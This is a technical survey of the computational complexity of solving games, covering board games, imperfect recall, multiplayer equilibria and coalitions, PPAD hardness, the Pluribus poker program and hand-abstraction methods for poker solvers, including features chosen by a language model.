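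Their proof encodes a logic circuit in the payoffs. For each wire, one player has an action that assigns it 1 and another that assigns it 0. The opponent's actions check these assignments. For example, one check earns the opponent points if the player assigns 1 to the output of an AND gate and 0 to one of its inputs. The player can guarantee a payoff of at least zero only if the circuit's output is 1, so finding the value of the game also evaluates the circuit. The problem is P-complete when the payoff table is explicit. It becomes EXP-complete when the game is given by a short description, which can generate an exponentially larger circuit. Ianovski (2014), in *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, proved EXP-completeness for games in which the players set true-or-false variables and a logical formula determines the winner.

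Board games can be just as hard even without hidden information. Complexity theorists let the board grow and ask whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. How hard this question is depends on how the rules handle repetition. Bläser and Czerner review results showing that, for both chess and checkers, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the game ends in a draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress, EXP-complete without such a rule, and EXPSPACE-complete if no position may ever recur. Banning repetition makes every game finite, but it makes the problem harder because whether a move is legal depends on the entire history of the game.

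In Go, positions can repeat through ko, where the players could capture and recapture the same point forever. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture, so longer cycles remain possible. Go is EXP-complete under these rules. Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position. *Playing Games with Algorithms* places Go under such rules between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. Bläser and Czerner proved that this version is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a circuit that recognises which positions have already occurred. Its exact complexity remains open when the input is only the position on the board.

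### Players who forget and games without end

Even with the game tree written out, solving a two-player zero-sum game is NP-hard if players can forget what they knew or did earlier (imperfect recall), according to *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020). In bridge, the card game that motivated that work, two partners with the same interests but different cards are like a single player who forgets one hand while playing the other. Some poker programs are also designed to forget earlier cards to save memory.

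The sequence form fails here because different sequences of a player's own actions can lead to the same information set. Suppose a player presses a red or a blue button three times, without remembering earlier presses or how many there were. The player wins if the first press is red but not all three are. Someone who presses red with probability p each time wins with probability p − p³. The best choice is p = 1/√3, or about 0.577, which wins 38.5% of the time. A linear program with whole-number coefficients has a rational solution, so it cannot produce this irrational probability.

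Some games are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a player can win, however long it runs. *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes a game with a single move, in which a player names a number and wins if a given computer program halts within that many steps. The player can win exactly when the program halts at all, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. In another example, with three moves, the second player has a winning reply to every opening, so a strategy that guarantees a win exists, but no computer program could carry it out. *Magic* (2019) shows that players of the commercial trading card game Magic: The Gathering can reach positions whose outcome is undecidable even though every remaining move is forced.

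Hidden information has a similar effect when play never ends. *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?* (2020) cites a result about an agent that faces only chance, not an opponent, and moves through a finite set of states without seeing exactly which one it is in. No algorithm can always determine whether the agent has a strategy that, with probability 1, eventually avoids a given set of bad states forever. The problem becomes decidable if the number of moves has a fixed limit and each move offers finitely many options, because a computer could then check every possibility, though this may take an impractical amount of computation.

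### Short robust strategies exist

One might suspect that large games are hard because their optimal strategies are too complicated to write down. In 1994, Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that this is not the main obstacle. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has n pure strategies, the agent can get within ε of the game value by choosing uniformly from a list of about

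ln(n) / (2ε²)

of its own pure strategies. For a million opposing strategies and ε = 0.1, that is 13.8/0.02, or about 690. For a trillion opposing strategies, the list is only twice as long. Precision costs much more, since reducing ε to 0.01 makes the list 100 times as long.

The proof starts with a list of k pure strategies drawn at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one opposing strategy, the probability that the list's average payoff is at least ε below the game value is at most e^(−2kε²). If k exceeds the bound, this probability is below 1/n, so the expected number of opposing strategies for which this happens is less than 1. Some draw must therefore produce a list for which it happens with no opposing strategy. But because the proof starts from an optimal strategy, it does not help someone who hasn't already found one.

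In games with many decisions, the list may not be short either. By Johanson's count, a limit hold'em player can face more than two billion essentially different combinations of cards in the last round alone. An opponent that chooses separately for each of them has at least 2^(2.4 billion) pure strategies. For ε = 0.1, the formula then gives a list of more than 80 billion entries, each of which is a complete plan for the game.

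In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe a game whose optimal strategy is very short but still hard to find. A defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, left and right, and an attacker with half the defender's total strength attacks one of them. Whoever is stronger there wins 1, and the other loses 1. The defender wins ties on the right, and a coin toss settles ties on the left. If the resources have strengths 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the defender can put 4, 5 and 6 at one target and 7 and 8 at the other, for a total of 15 at each. It should do this two thirds of the time and otherwise put everything on the left, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/3. If the resources can't be divided equally, the best guarantee is 0.

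In either case the defender needs to mix only two deployments. But to know which case applies, it must determine whether it can split the strengths into two groups with equal sums. This is the Partition problem, which is NP-complete.

### Checking a guarantee means solving the opponent's problem

Once the agent has fixed its strategy, the opponent faces a planning problem in which the agent's behaviour is part of the environment. A claimed guarantee holds if the opponent's best plan still leaves the agent with at least the promised payoff. If the opponent has perfect recall and the game tree is available, a computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the tree. It works backwards from the end of the game and picks the opponent's best action at each information set, weighting positions by how likely the agent and chance are to bring them about.

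Without a tree of manageable size, the check can be hard even for a short interaction. Suppose the agent is a large neural network, the opponent sends it a string of 100 bits, and the opponent wins if the network outputs 1. A neural network can imitate any logic circuit using about as many units as the circuit has gates. Deciding whether the opponent can win is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether some input makes a given circuit output 1, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Trying every input would take about 10^30 runs of the network. Real agents also face opponents that act over many steps and so have more plans to choose from.

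Refuting a guarantee is easier than proving it, because one winning input is enough and anyone can confirm it by running the network. No one knows a general way to write a short proof that no winning input exists, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

### Approximation, typical games and special structure

The hardness results describe the worst games of each kind and mostly concern exact answers. For games defined by a circuit, Fortnow and colleagues found a way to get within a fixed distance of the game value that takes much less computation. Their randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time if it has a fast solver for NP problems. In each round, the algorithm uses the solver to find an almost best reply to the agent's current strategy, then gives less weight to the agent's pure strategies that do badly against that reply. With exact best replies, the agent's average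 strategy after T rounds is within 3√(ln(n)/T) of optimal, where n is now the number of the agent's own pure strategies. A million pure strategies and an error of 0.1 require about 12,400 rounds. The algorithm never writes out the weights, because it can reconstruct them from the list of past replies. Existing NP solvers also take exponential time in the worst case, but they handle many large practical problems.

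This kind of approximation is too coarse for guarantees about rare events, because an estimate that may be off by 0.01 cannot distinguish a failure probability of zero from one in a million. An estimate correct to within a constant factor could distinguish them, but Fortnow and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such estimates are strictly harder to compute.

Typical instances can also be far easier than the worst ones. In the game with two targets, the difficulty comes from resource strengths with many digits. For 100 resources with whole-number strengths of up to 1,000, a program can track which totals are reachable and settle the question in about 10 million steps, although there are 2^100 deployments. Go players regularly work out ladders, in which one side chases a group of stones by repeatedly threatening to capture it. According to Bläser and Czerner,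 deciding whether the group can escape is PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size. On an ordinary board, the chase usually follows a single forced line. The results for growing boards do not directly apply to the standard 19-by-19 board, which is a single finite game.

The structure of some games also makes a guarantee faster to check. If no information is hidden, a proof that a player can force a win needs only one good move at each of that player's turns and every possible reply by the opponent. In a game of ten alternating moves with ten options each, such a proof covers 100,000 of the 10 billion possible endings. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes such strategies as small certificates, which a computer can check in time proportional to their length rather than the size of the game.

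## Three or more players and mixed interests

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, regardless of the number of players or their interests. But outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy does not by itself guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff. The game has no single value, different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, and a player who follows one equilibrium has no protection if the others follow a different one.

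In games with three or more players, players who each compute an equilibrium separately may not end up playing one together. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Even spacing is an equilibrium because nobody gains by moving. Rotating the whole arrangement gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one separately, their chosen points will probably not be evenly spaced.

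Suppose three players each choose a point on a ring of length 1, and each player's payoff is the distance to the nearest rival. Even spacing is an equilibrium that gives everyone 1/3. If each player follows a different, randomly rotated version of that arrangement, the average payoff falls to 1/6. Choosing points at random is also an equilibrium, because no point is better than any other, but it gives everyone half the average payoff of even spacing. As Facebook AI notes in its account of the same research, a player in such a game can lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

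### A coalition with and without a secret coin

Suppose an agent and two opponents each call heads or tails at the same time. The opponents win 1 from the agent if their calls match each other but not the agent's. Otherwise nobody pays.

If the opponents call heads independently with probabilities p and q, they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) when the agent calls heads and pq when it calls tails. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The opponents can guarantee 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin, but they then disagree half the time.

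If the two adversaries share a fair coin that the agent cannot see, they can both call whatever it shows. They then always agree, and the agent guesses wrong half the time, so they win with probability 1/2. They cannot guarantee a higher probability, because an agent that tosses its own fair coin loses at most half the time whatever they do.

The agent can therefore guarantee an expected loss of at most 1/2. If the opponents have no shared coin and the agent knows their probabilities, it can keep its expected loss to 1/4. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap in two-player zero-sum games, but here the gap closes only if the opponents can coordinate in secret and so act as a single player.

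| Equilibrium | Agent's loss in equilibrium | Agent's worst loss if it keeps its strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone calls heads | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone tosses their own fair coin | 1/4 | 1/2 |

When everyone calls heads, neither opponent can gain by switching alone, because the two would then disagree. If both switch to tails, they win every round against an agent that keeps calling heads. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin is safer, but two opponents who know this can both call heads every time and win half the rounds on average. They need a secret coin only against an agent that can learn or predict their calls.

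Opponents can easily get such coins. One can send another an encrypted message, or two copies of a program can start from the same random seed. A guarantee against several opponents therefore needs an explicit assumption about whether they can share secrets.

Coordination can matter far more in larger games. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) describes a game in which a team wins only if all its members choose the same action as their adversary. With three members and ten actions, the team can guarantee a 1/10 chance of winning with a shared coin and a 1/1,000 chance without one. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is the largest possible gain for a team of that size with that many actions. For a team of t members with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, a shared coin multiplies what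 the team can guarantee by at most m^(t−1).

Communication during play can help even more. In another of Celli and Gatti's examples, one team member only watches the adversary's move and reports it to the rest of the team, which lets the team win every time. However, they found that teams in randomly generated games lost very little by being unable to communicate.

### How hard equilibria are to find

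Complexity theorists classify the search for a Nash equilibrium using a class called PPAD rather than NP, because NP is designed for questions whose answer may be no, and an equilibrium always exists. The model problem for PPAD involves a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point with a link out but none in, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the path from the given point has to stop somewhere. But the network may have exponentially many points, described only by a short rule for finding each point's neighbours. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in PPAD, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

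In 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two-player games. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) lists later refinements. The problem remains hard if every payoff is 1 or −1. It also remains hard if players may gain a little by deviating, as long as the allowed gain must shrink as a power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions.

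These results apply even when the payoff table is written out in full, so the difficulty does not come from describing huge games compactly. The exemption for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to three players because, as Brown and Sandholm point out, adding a dummy player with no real choices turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The dummy receives whatever payoff makes the total zero.

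Rubinstein studied rougher approximations, in which players can gain at most a small constant by deviating. In *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014), he proved that finding such an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard in games with many players, a fixed number of actions each and payoffs computed by a circuit. In 2016, he showed that, under a stronger assumption about the hardness of PPAD, finding one in a two-player game with an explicit payoff table requires quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for n actions. For 1,000 actions, this is about 10^30 with a base-2 logarithm.

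Repeating a game makes equilibria easier to find for two players but not for three. Players can agree on a schedule of moves and punish anyone who departs from it, but Borgs and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard with three players. Their proof adds a third player, the "kibitzer", to a two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the other players and names an alternative action, and that player pays the kibitzer however much more the alternative would have earned. The original two players can keep the kibitzer's winnings at zero only by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

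### Computing the best coalition

An agent can use a linear program to find the highest payoff it can guarantee itself, because it can treat all its opponents as one. It is harder to compute how low the opponents can hold the agent's payoff when they must randomise independently. Borgs and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard with two such opponents, even to within 3/n² when all payoffs are 0 or 1.

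The proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. Each opponent names a point and a colour for it. The agent picks one opponent and guesses which point it named, scoring 1 if the guess is right or if the opponents expose an invalid colouring, for example by giving linked points the same colour. If a valid colouring of the n points exists, the opponents can follow it and name points at random, which limits the agent's expected score to 1/n. If none exists, the agent can always get an expected score of at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). For ten points, these scores are 0.1 and about 0.103, and telling the two cases apart solves the colouring problem.

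*Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm for approximating minmax values to within a constant error. The algorithm searches through short lists of actions for each opponent, using Lipton and Young's result that such lists can come close to an optimal strategy. It is still slow, because two opponents with ten actions each and an error of 0.1 require more than 10^26 combinations, by Basilico and colleagues' count. Hansen and colleagues also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent has a fixed number of actions.

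This hardness does not protect an agent whose opponents share randomness that the agent cannot see. Those opponents act as a single player and can find their best strategy by linear programming, though the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

Finding a coordinated team's best strategy is also hard when its members have private information. The problem is NP-hard because such a team, like a pair of bridge partners, resembles a single player who forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games with such teams on both sides. If the members coordinate beforehand, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP solver. If they randomise independently, it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there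 a plan that no reply defeats?"

They also give a method whose cost depends on how unequally information is spread within a team. It represents the team's strategies with a structure of size proportional to

H · (b + 1)^(k+1),

where H is the number of positions in the game, b the largest number of actions at any position, and k a measure of how much the members' information differs. With two actions, the multiplier is 9 for k = 1 and about 177,000 for k = 10. Colluding poker players are one of their examples of such a team.

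Games between two teams whose members act independently are hard to analyse even without private information. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete. When a team faces a single opponent, the problem is complete for CLS, a class contained in PPAD. In that case, an approximate equilibrium can be found in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gain from deviating, according to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025). But that equilibrium may be bad for the team, like the one in which everyone calls heads.

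| Task | Game | Accuracy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nash equilibrium | Two players, zero-sum, explicit table | Exact | Polynomial |
| Find a Nash equilibrium | Two players, mixed interests, explicit table | Power of 1/n | PPAD-complete |
| Find a Nash equilibrium | Many players, payoffs from a circuit | Small constant | PPAD-hard |
| Find a Nash equilibrium | Two independent players against two, zero-sum | Power of 1/n | PPAD-complete |
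| Find how low two independent opponents can hold a player | Three players, explicit table | Power of 1/n | NP-hard |
| Find a team's best coordinated strategy | Private information, explicit game tree | Exact | NP-hard |

### Avoiding only the worst response

Requiring less of the players might make the problem easier. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) requires only that nobody play a worst response, meaning an action that does strictly worse than all the player's alternatives given what the others do. The paper considers only pure strategies, so players may not randomise.

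Some games have no outcome in which every player's action is the best response to the others' actions. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each choose 0, 1 or 2. To find a player's payoff, add the three choices to that player's label (1, 2 or 3), divide by 3 and take the remainder. The three payoffs are always 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the player who earns 0 would have earned more with either of the other choices.

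Ahunbay and colleagues use groups of players like these to encode the inputs of a logic circuit. If the players' choices make the circuit output 1, everyone receives a bonus and no one wants to change their choice. Otherwise, someone in each group is playing a worst response. Deciding whether a game has an outcome without worst responses is therefore NP-complete when a circuit computes the payoffs. Deciding whether such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium is also NP-complete.

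The difficulty comes from satisfying every player at once. A single player who knows the others' choices can avoid its worst response by comparing its actions. If each player has ten actions, choosing at random gives each at least a 90% chance of avoiding the worst one, so it is easy to find an outcome in which 90% of players do so. Requiring any larger share is NP-hard. If players must instead choose their best response, the threshold is only 10%. The problem also becomes easy when each player affects few others and has many actions. With at most three neighbours per player, 28 actions are enough to guarantee that an outcome that works for every player exists and that a randomised algorithm can find it quickly.

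### Agents trained by imitation

If computing an equilibrium is too hard, an agent might copy experts who already play one. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies how much a player could gain by deviating when the others have learned from recorded expert play. Rewards in the paper's games lie between −1 and 1 and are discounted by a factor γ per step, so a deviation can gain at most 2/(1 − γ).

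Players that imitate experts perfectly on the recorded data can still be exploited. Experts in equilibrium may never visit some states, because each knows how the others would respond there. The recordings then contain no information about those states, and a deviating player can lead the imitators there and exploit whatever they do. Bergerault and colleagues give a game in which the imitators reproduce exactly how often the experts visit each state and take each action, yet the gain from deviating grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

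Matching only the states is worse, because it can fail even when the experts visit every state. In one cooperative two-player game, the imitators visit each state as often as the experts do but choose the wrong combination of actions. One of them could gain at least (5/3)/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is about 167 out of a possible 200 when γ = 0.99.

Nor does the size of the imitation error reveal how exploitable the result is. Computing the smallest gain from deviating that is consistent with a given error is PPAD-hard, even for a known two-player game played once. Bergerault and colleagues do obtain a guarantee if every expert's strategy is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. With n players and an average imitation error of ε, no player can then gain more than

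2nε / (1 − γ)².

For two players and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40,000ε, which improves on the trivial limit of 200 only if ε is below 0.005. Few competitive games have dominant strategies, but a similar bound holds if best responses change little when the other players' behaviour changes slightly.

### What an agent can still secure

In every finite game, the agent can still guarantee its maximin payoff even if all the other players conspire against it, but this payoff is often too low to be useful. In six-player poker, a player who folds every hand loses at most 250 mbb/g, because the forced bets total 1.5 big blinds every six hands. The maximin payoff is therefore at least −250 mbb/g. It is at most 0, because the other five players could all copy the agent's strategy, and with rotating seats everyone would then break even on average. A strategy that is safe against five colluding opponents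 may also win little from five who compete with one another.

A learner can also still achieve low regret against several opponents. Its average payoff is then at least its maximin payoff minus its average regret, and it does better when its opponents coordinate poorly. In the coin-calling game, its average loss in the long run is at most 1/2 against any opponents, and at most 1/4 against two opponents who keep to fixed, independent probabilities.

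If all players use low-regret algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a single action. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) computes equilibria of this kind instead of Nash equilibria, which are PPAD-hard to find in its setting. But a player may still do better by switching to a different algorithm when the others use a low-regret one. Borgs and colleagues showed that, unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient general-purpose algorithm is always a best reply to itself in repeated games with three or more players.

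Some games have enough structure for better bounds. Zhao, Trott and colleagues, in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, consider an agent that commits to a policy, such as a tax schedule, before several others respond. The agent's worst case is the worst coarse correlated equilibrium that its policy could lead to, which is NP-hard to find in general. In linear congestion games, where the cost of a route or other resource rises linearly with its number of users, their algorithm finds an equilibrium that does at least 40% as much damage as the worst one. The agent's loss is therefore at most 2.5 times the damage found, apart from a small error. For larger problems, they replace part of the algorithm with ordinary reinforcement learning, which loses the formal bound but produced tax policies that raised welfare in a simulated economy by up to 15%.

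### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em, a game for which no useful worst-case guarantee was available. They aimed to beat strong human players consistently, not to reach any particular kind of equilibrium. Pluribus used a form of CFR to compute its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, and refined that strategy by searching during play.

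With more than two players, CFR is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium. It still keeps regret low and eventually stops using any action that does worse than a particular alternative no matter what the other players do. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on a 64-core server and cost an estimated $144.

| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's winnings (mbb/g) | Standard error (mbb/g) | One-sided p-value |
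|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

All the professionals had won more than $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from the results, but in the experiment with five professionals, the two-sided 95% interval for Pluribus's win rate still ran from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Elias lost 40 mbb/g, and Ferguson lost 25 mbb/g, which was not statistically significant on its own.

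These results show that Pluribus was profitable against strong players, but they do not bound its possible losses to a coalition or to an opponent trained against it. The five copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus neither adapts to its opponents nor knows who they are. The professionals who faced a single copy could study its habits over 12 days, because each player kept the same alias. But they had little reason to cooperate against it, because Brown and Sandholm divided $50,000 among them according to performance.

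## How poker programs shrink the game with abstraction

No computer could hold the CFR tables for no-limit hold'em, so the programs that play it solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, which designers make by merging situations or dropping actions. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes a three-stage procedure. Designers first build the abstraction, usually with an algorithm. They then run CFR or another solver on it to find an approximate equilibrium. During play, the program matches each real situation to one in the abstraction and follows the strategy stored there.

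As Sandholm points out, abstraction amounts to restricting the players' strategies. If it merges two hands, the program has to play both the same way. If it drops a bet size, the program never makes that bet and has no stored reply to it. The solver usually computes a strategy against an opponent under the same restrictions, but a real opponent can tell every hand apart and bet any amount.

### Merging equivalent hands

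In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Three shared cards follow, then a fourth, then a fifth. Players bet after each deal, so a hand has up to four rounds of betting. A player can start with any of 1,326 two-card combinations. No suit outranks another, so before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of hearts are worth the same as the ace and king of spades. Merging such hands leaves 169 types: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit, and 78 in different suits.

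This kind of merging is lossless, because an equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full one. Researchers used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion positions. It does not shrink Texas hold'em enough, because four suits can be rearranged in only 24 ways. Merging equivalent suits therefore reduces the number of card combinations by a factor of at most 24, which leaves more than two billion in the last round.

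### Grouping hands by strength

Larger savings require lossy abstraction, which puts merely similar hands into the same group, or bucket. A common measure of similarity is expected hand strength, the probability of beating a random opposing hand, averaged over the shared cards still to come. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) describes the standard method as sorting the hands by strength and cutting the list into buckets of equal size.

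Hands with the same expected strength can differ in how likely they are to become strong. Suppose one hand will have a strength of 0.5 whatever card comes next, while another will end up at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an expected strength of 0.5. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, average the square of the strength instead, which gives 0.25 for the first hand and 0.5 for the second. This measure ranks weak hands that might become strong higher than expected strength does.

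One abstraction of limit hold'em sorts starting hands into five buckets, with average expected strength ranging from 0.38 in the lowest bucket to 0.64 in the highest. The highest bucket contains about 265 of the 1,326 starting hands, so the program has to play a pair of aces, the best starting hand, like any other hand in the top fifth. Each time more cards are dealt, the algorithm divides every bucket again.

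| Buckets per division | Bucket sequences by the last round | Information sets | Memory for CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 3.6 million | 140 megabytes |
| 8 | 4,096 | 23.6 million | 934 megabytes |
| 12 | 20,736 | 118.7 million | 4.7 gigabytes |

The full game has nearly 90 million times as many information sets as the five-bucket version.

Later methods, called potential-aware, compare hands by the whole distribution of their future strength. They describe each hand by its probabilities of moving into each bucket of the next round, so grouping similar hands requires a measure of distance between distributions. Suppose three hands are certain to have strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 after the next card. Euclidean distance treats all three distributions as equally far apart because they do not overlap. Earth mover's distance instead multiplies the probability that has to move by how far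 it must go, so the first two hands are 0.1 apart and the first and third are 0.8 apart. According to *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016), grouping hands by earth mover's distance significantly outperforms other approaches.

The k-means clustering algorithm can then sort the hands into buckets. The designer chooses the number of buckets, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the hands. It assigns each hand to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its hands, and repeats both steps until the buckets stop changing. The buckets can differ in size, so a few unusual hands may form their own bucket.

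### Letting the program forget

A program that remembers every bucket it has been in needs a separate strategy for each sequence of buckets. Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018), in *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, note that remembering everything makes the number of decision points grow exponentially with the number of moves. With ten buckets after each of the four deals, there are 10,000 sequences by the last round, but the program can sort its current cards into only ten buckets for any given history. If it forgets its earlier buckets, it can use the same amount of computer memory for 10,000 buckets based on its current cards. The leading method in 2015 combined this forgetting with potential-aware grouping.

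Forgetting makes the smaller game harder to solve, and CFR loses its general guarantee of approaching an equilibrium. Čermák and his co-authors developed two algorithms that restore the guarantee. Both start with a very forgetful abstraction and return information to the players where it is needed. One algorithm refines the abstraction when its progress falls behind what theory guarantees for CFR+ in the original game. In their experiments, the final abstraction needed as little as 0.9% of the original game's information sets.

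Poker programs usually discard all information about their earlier cards. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows what is lost, first in Leduc hold'em, which uses a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears before the second round of betting. A player with a jack when the shared card is a queen ties with one of the four remaining cards and loses to the other three, as does a player with a queen when the shared card is a jack. A program that considers only present and future outcomes merges these two situations, so it can't tell in the second round whether it held a jack or a queen in the first. This merging reduces the nine combinations of private and shared card to three classes.

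The same effect is much larger in Texas hold'em, as their counts of distinguishable classes show.

| Betting round | Lossless merging | Earlier rounds forgotten | Earlier rounds remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| Fourth | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

The figures for forgetful programs are upper limits. In the last round, such a program can distinguish at most 20,687 classes of hands, however many buckets it has. No more cards are coming by then, so it can distinguish hands only by how many of the 990 possible opposing hands each one beats, ties with or loses to.

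Fu and colleagues tested how ignoring earlier betting rounds affects exploitability in a smaller game with 40 cards and three rounds. Strategies that ignored earlier rounds were significantly more exploitable than strategies that used them, whose exploitability was close to that of the lossless version. But the strategies that used earlier rounds also had nearly 13 times as many classes in the last round (51,228 against 3,957), so the comparison was uneven.

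A second method removes that advantage. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the same game. The method describes a hand by its probabilities of losing, tying and winning, both now and in earlier rounds. It measures the earth mover's distance between two hands in each round, adds the distances with chosen weights, and groups the hands by k-means. With the same number of classes as the forgetful abstraction, it produced significantly better strategies. Keeping some information about earlier rounds can therefore improve strategies even when it leaves fewer distinctions between current hands.

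### Finding better features

Hand strength also doesn't measure how a player's own cards limit what the opponent can hold. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, give the example of a player who holds the ace of hearts and the two of spades when three of the shared cards are hearts. The hand is weak, but the opponent cannot have the best flush (five cards of one suit) because that requires the ace of hearts. So the player can bluff more aggressively than with most hands of similar strength.

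Their method captures such differences by running CFR briefly on the full game, recording each hand's expected payoff at every decision point, and grouping hands with similar payoffs by k-means. After ten iterations, the strategies were still far from equilibrium, but the ranking of hands already had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking from a nearly solved game.

In tests on the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, grouping hands by strength into 200 buckets gave an exploitability of 0.189% of the pot. The new method reduced this to 0.143% after 500 preliminary iterations, but with only ten it did slightly worse than grouping by strength, at 0.202%. The gain was larger in a variant with two sets of shared cards, where no single ranking of hands works well. There, ten iterations reduced exploitability from 0.181% to 0.036%. The method only works if the full game is small enough to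 run CFR on it for at least a few iterations.

Li and Huang remove this requirement in *Abstraction Agent* by having a language model choose the features. The main version uses GPT-5.5 and has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the game and proposes features, typically three to eight, each scored from 0 to 1. One is a hand's vulnerability to being overtaken by later cards. The model also describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would look like.
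2. The model scores every possible hand on each feature, in batches of 20 to 30 hands.
3. The program discards features that barely vary and drops one of any pair that are almost duplicates.
4. K-means groups the hands by their remaining scores.

CFR then solves the smaller game. The main test used two no-limit hold'em situations with one shared card to come. Both came from the published material on Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. The baseline also used k-means, but grouped hands by expected strength alone. The table gives average exploitability over ten runs as a percentage of the pot.

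| Buckets | First situation: model's features | First situation: baseline | Second situation: model's features | Second situation: baseline | Average ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.37 | 3.35 | 13.59 | 10.88 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 4.83 | 5.92 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 2.56 | 0.38 |

With 20 buckets, the model's features were 28% worse than the baseline, but they were 22% better with 50 buckets and 62% better with 100. Li and Huang explain that extra features help only when there are enough buckets to separate hands along several dimensions.

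However, expected strength is a fairly weak baseline. At 50 buckets, a method that also uses the spread of future strength did better than the language model, with exploitability of 0.53% and 2.54% in the two situations. The results also depended on which language model chose the features. With Llama 3.3 70B, exploitability was higher than the baseline's in both situations, even with 100 buckets.

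GPT-5.5 might have reproduced useful features from poker books in its training data, so Li and Huang also tested it on a betting game they invented about racing vehicles. In that game, GPT-5.5's features beat a ranking by expected distance at every number of buckets, by 8% with five buckets and 34% with 30. They had no clear advantage over a method that also accounted for how much the distance varied with the terrain.

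### Keeping only a few bet sizes

No-limit hold'em also needs action abstraction, which limits the available moves. With 20,000 chips, a player can have about 20,000 bets to choose from, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. A small abstraction might keep only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The reduction grows with each bet in a hand. Four bets in a row can follow 16 patterns if there are two bet sizes, but up to 100 million if there are 100.

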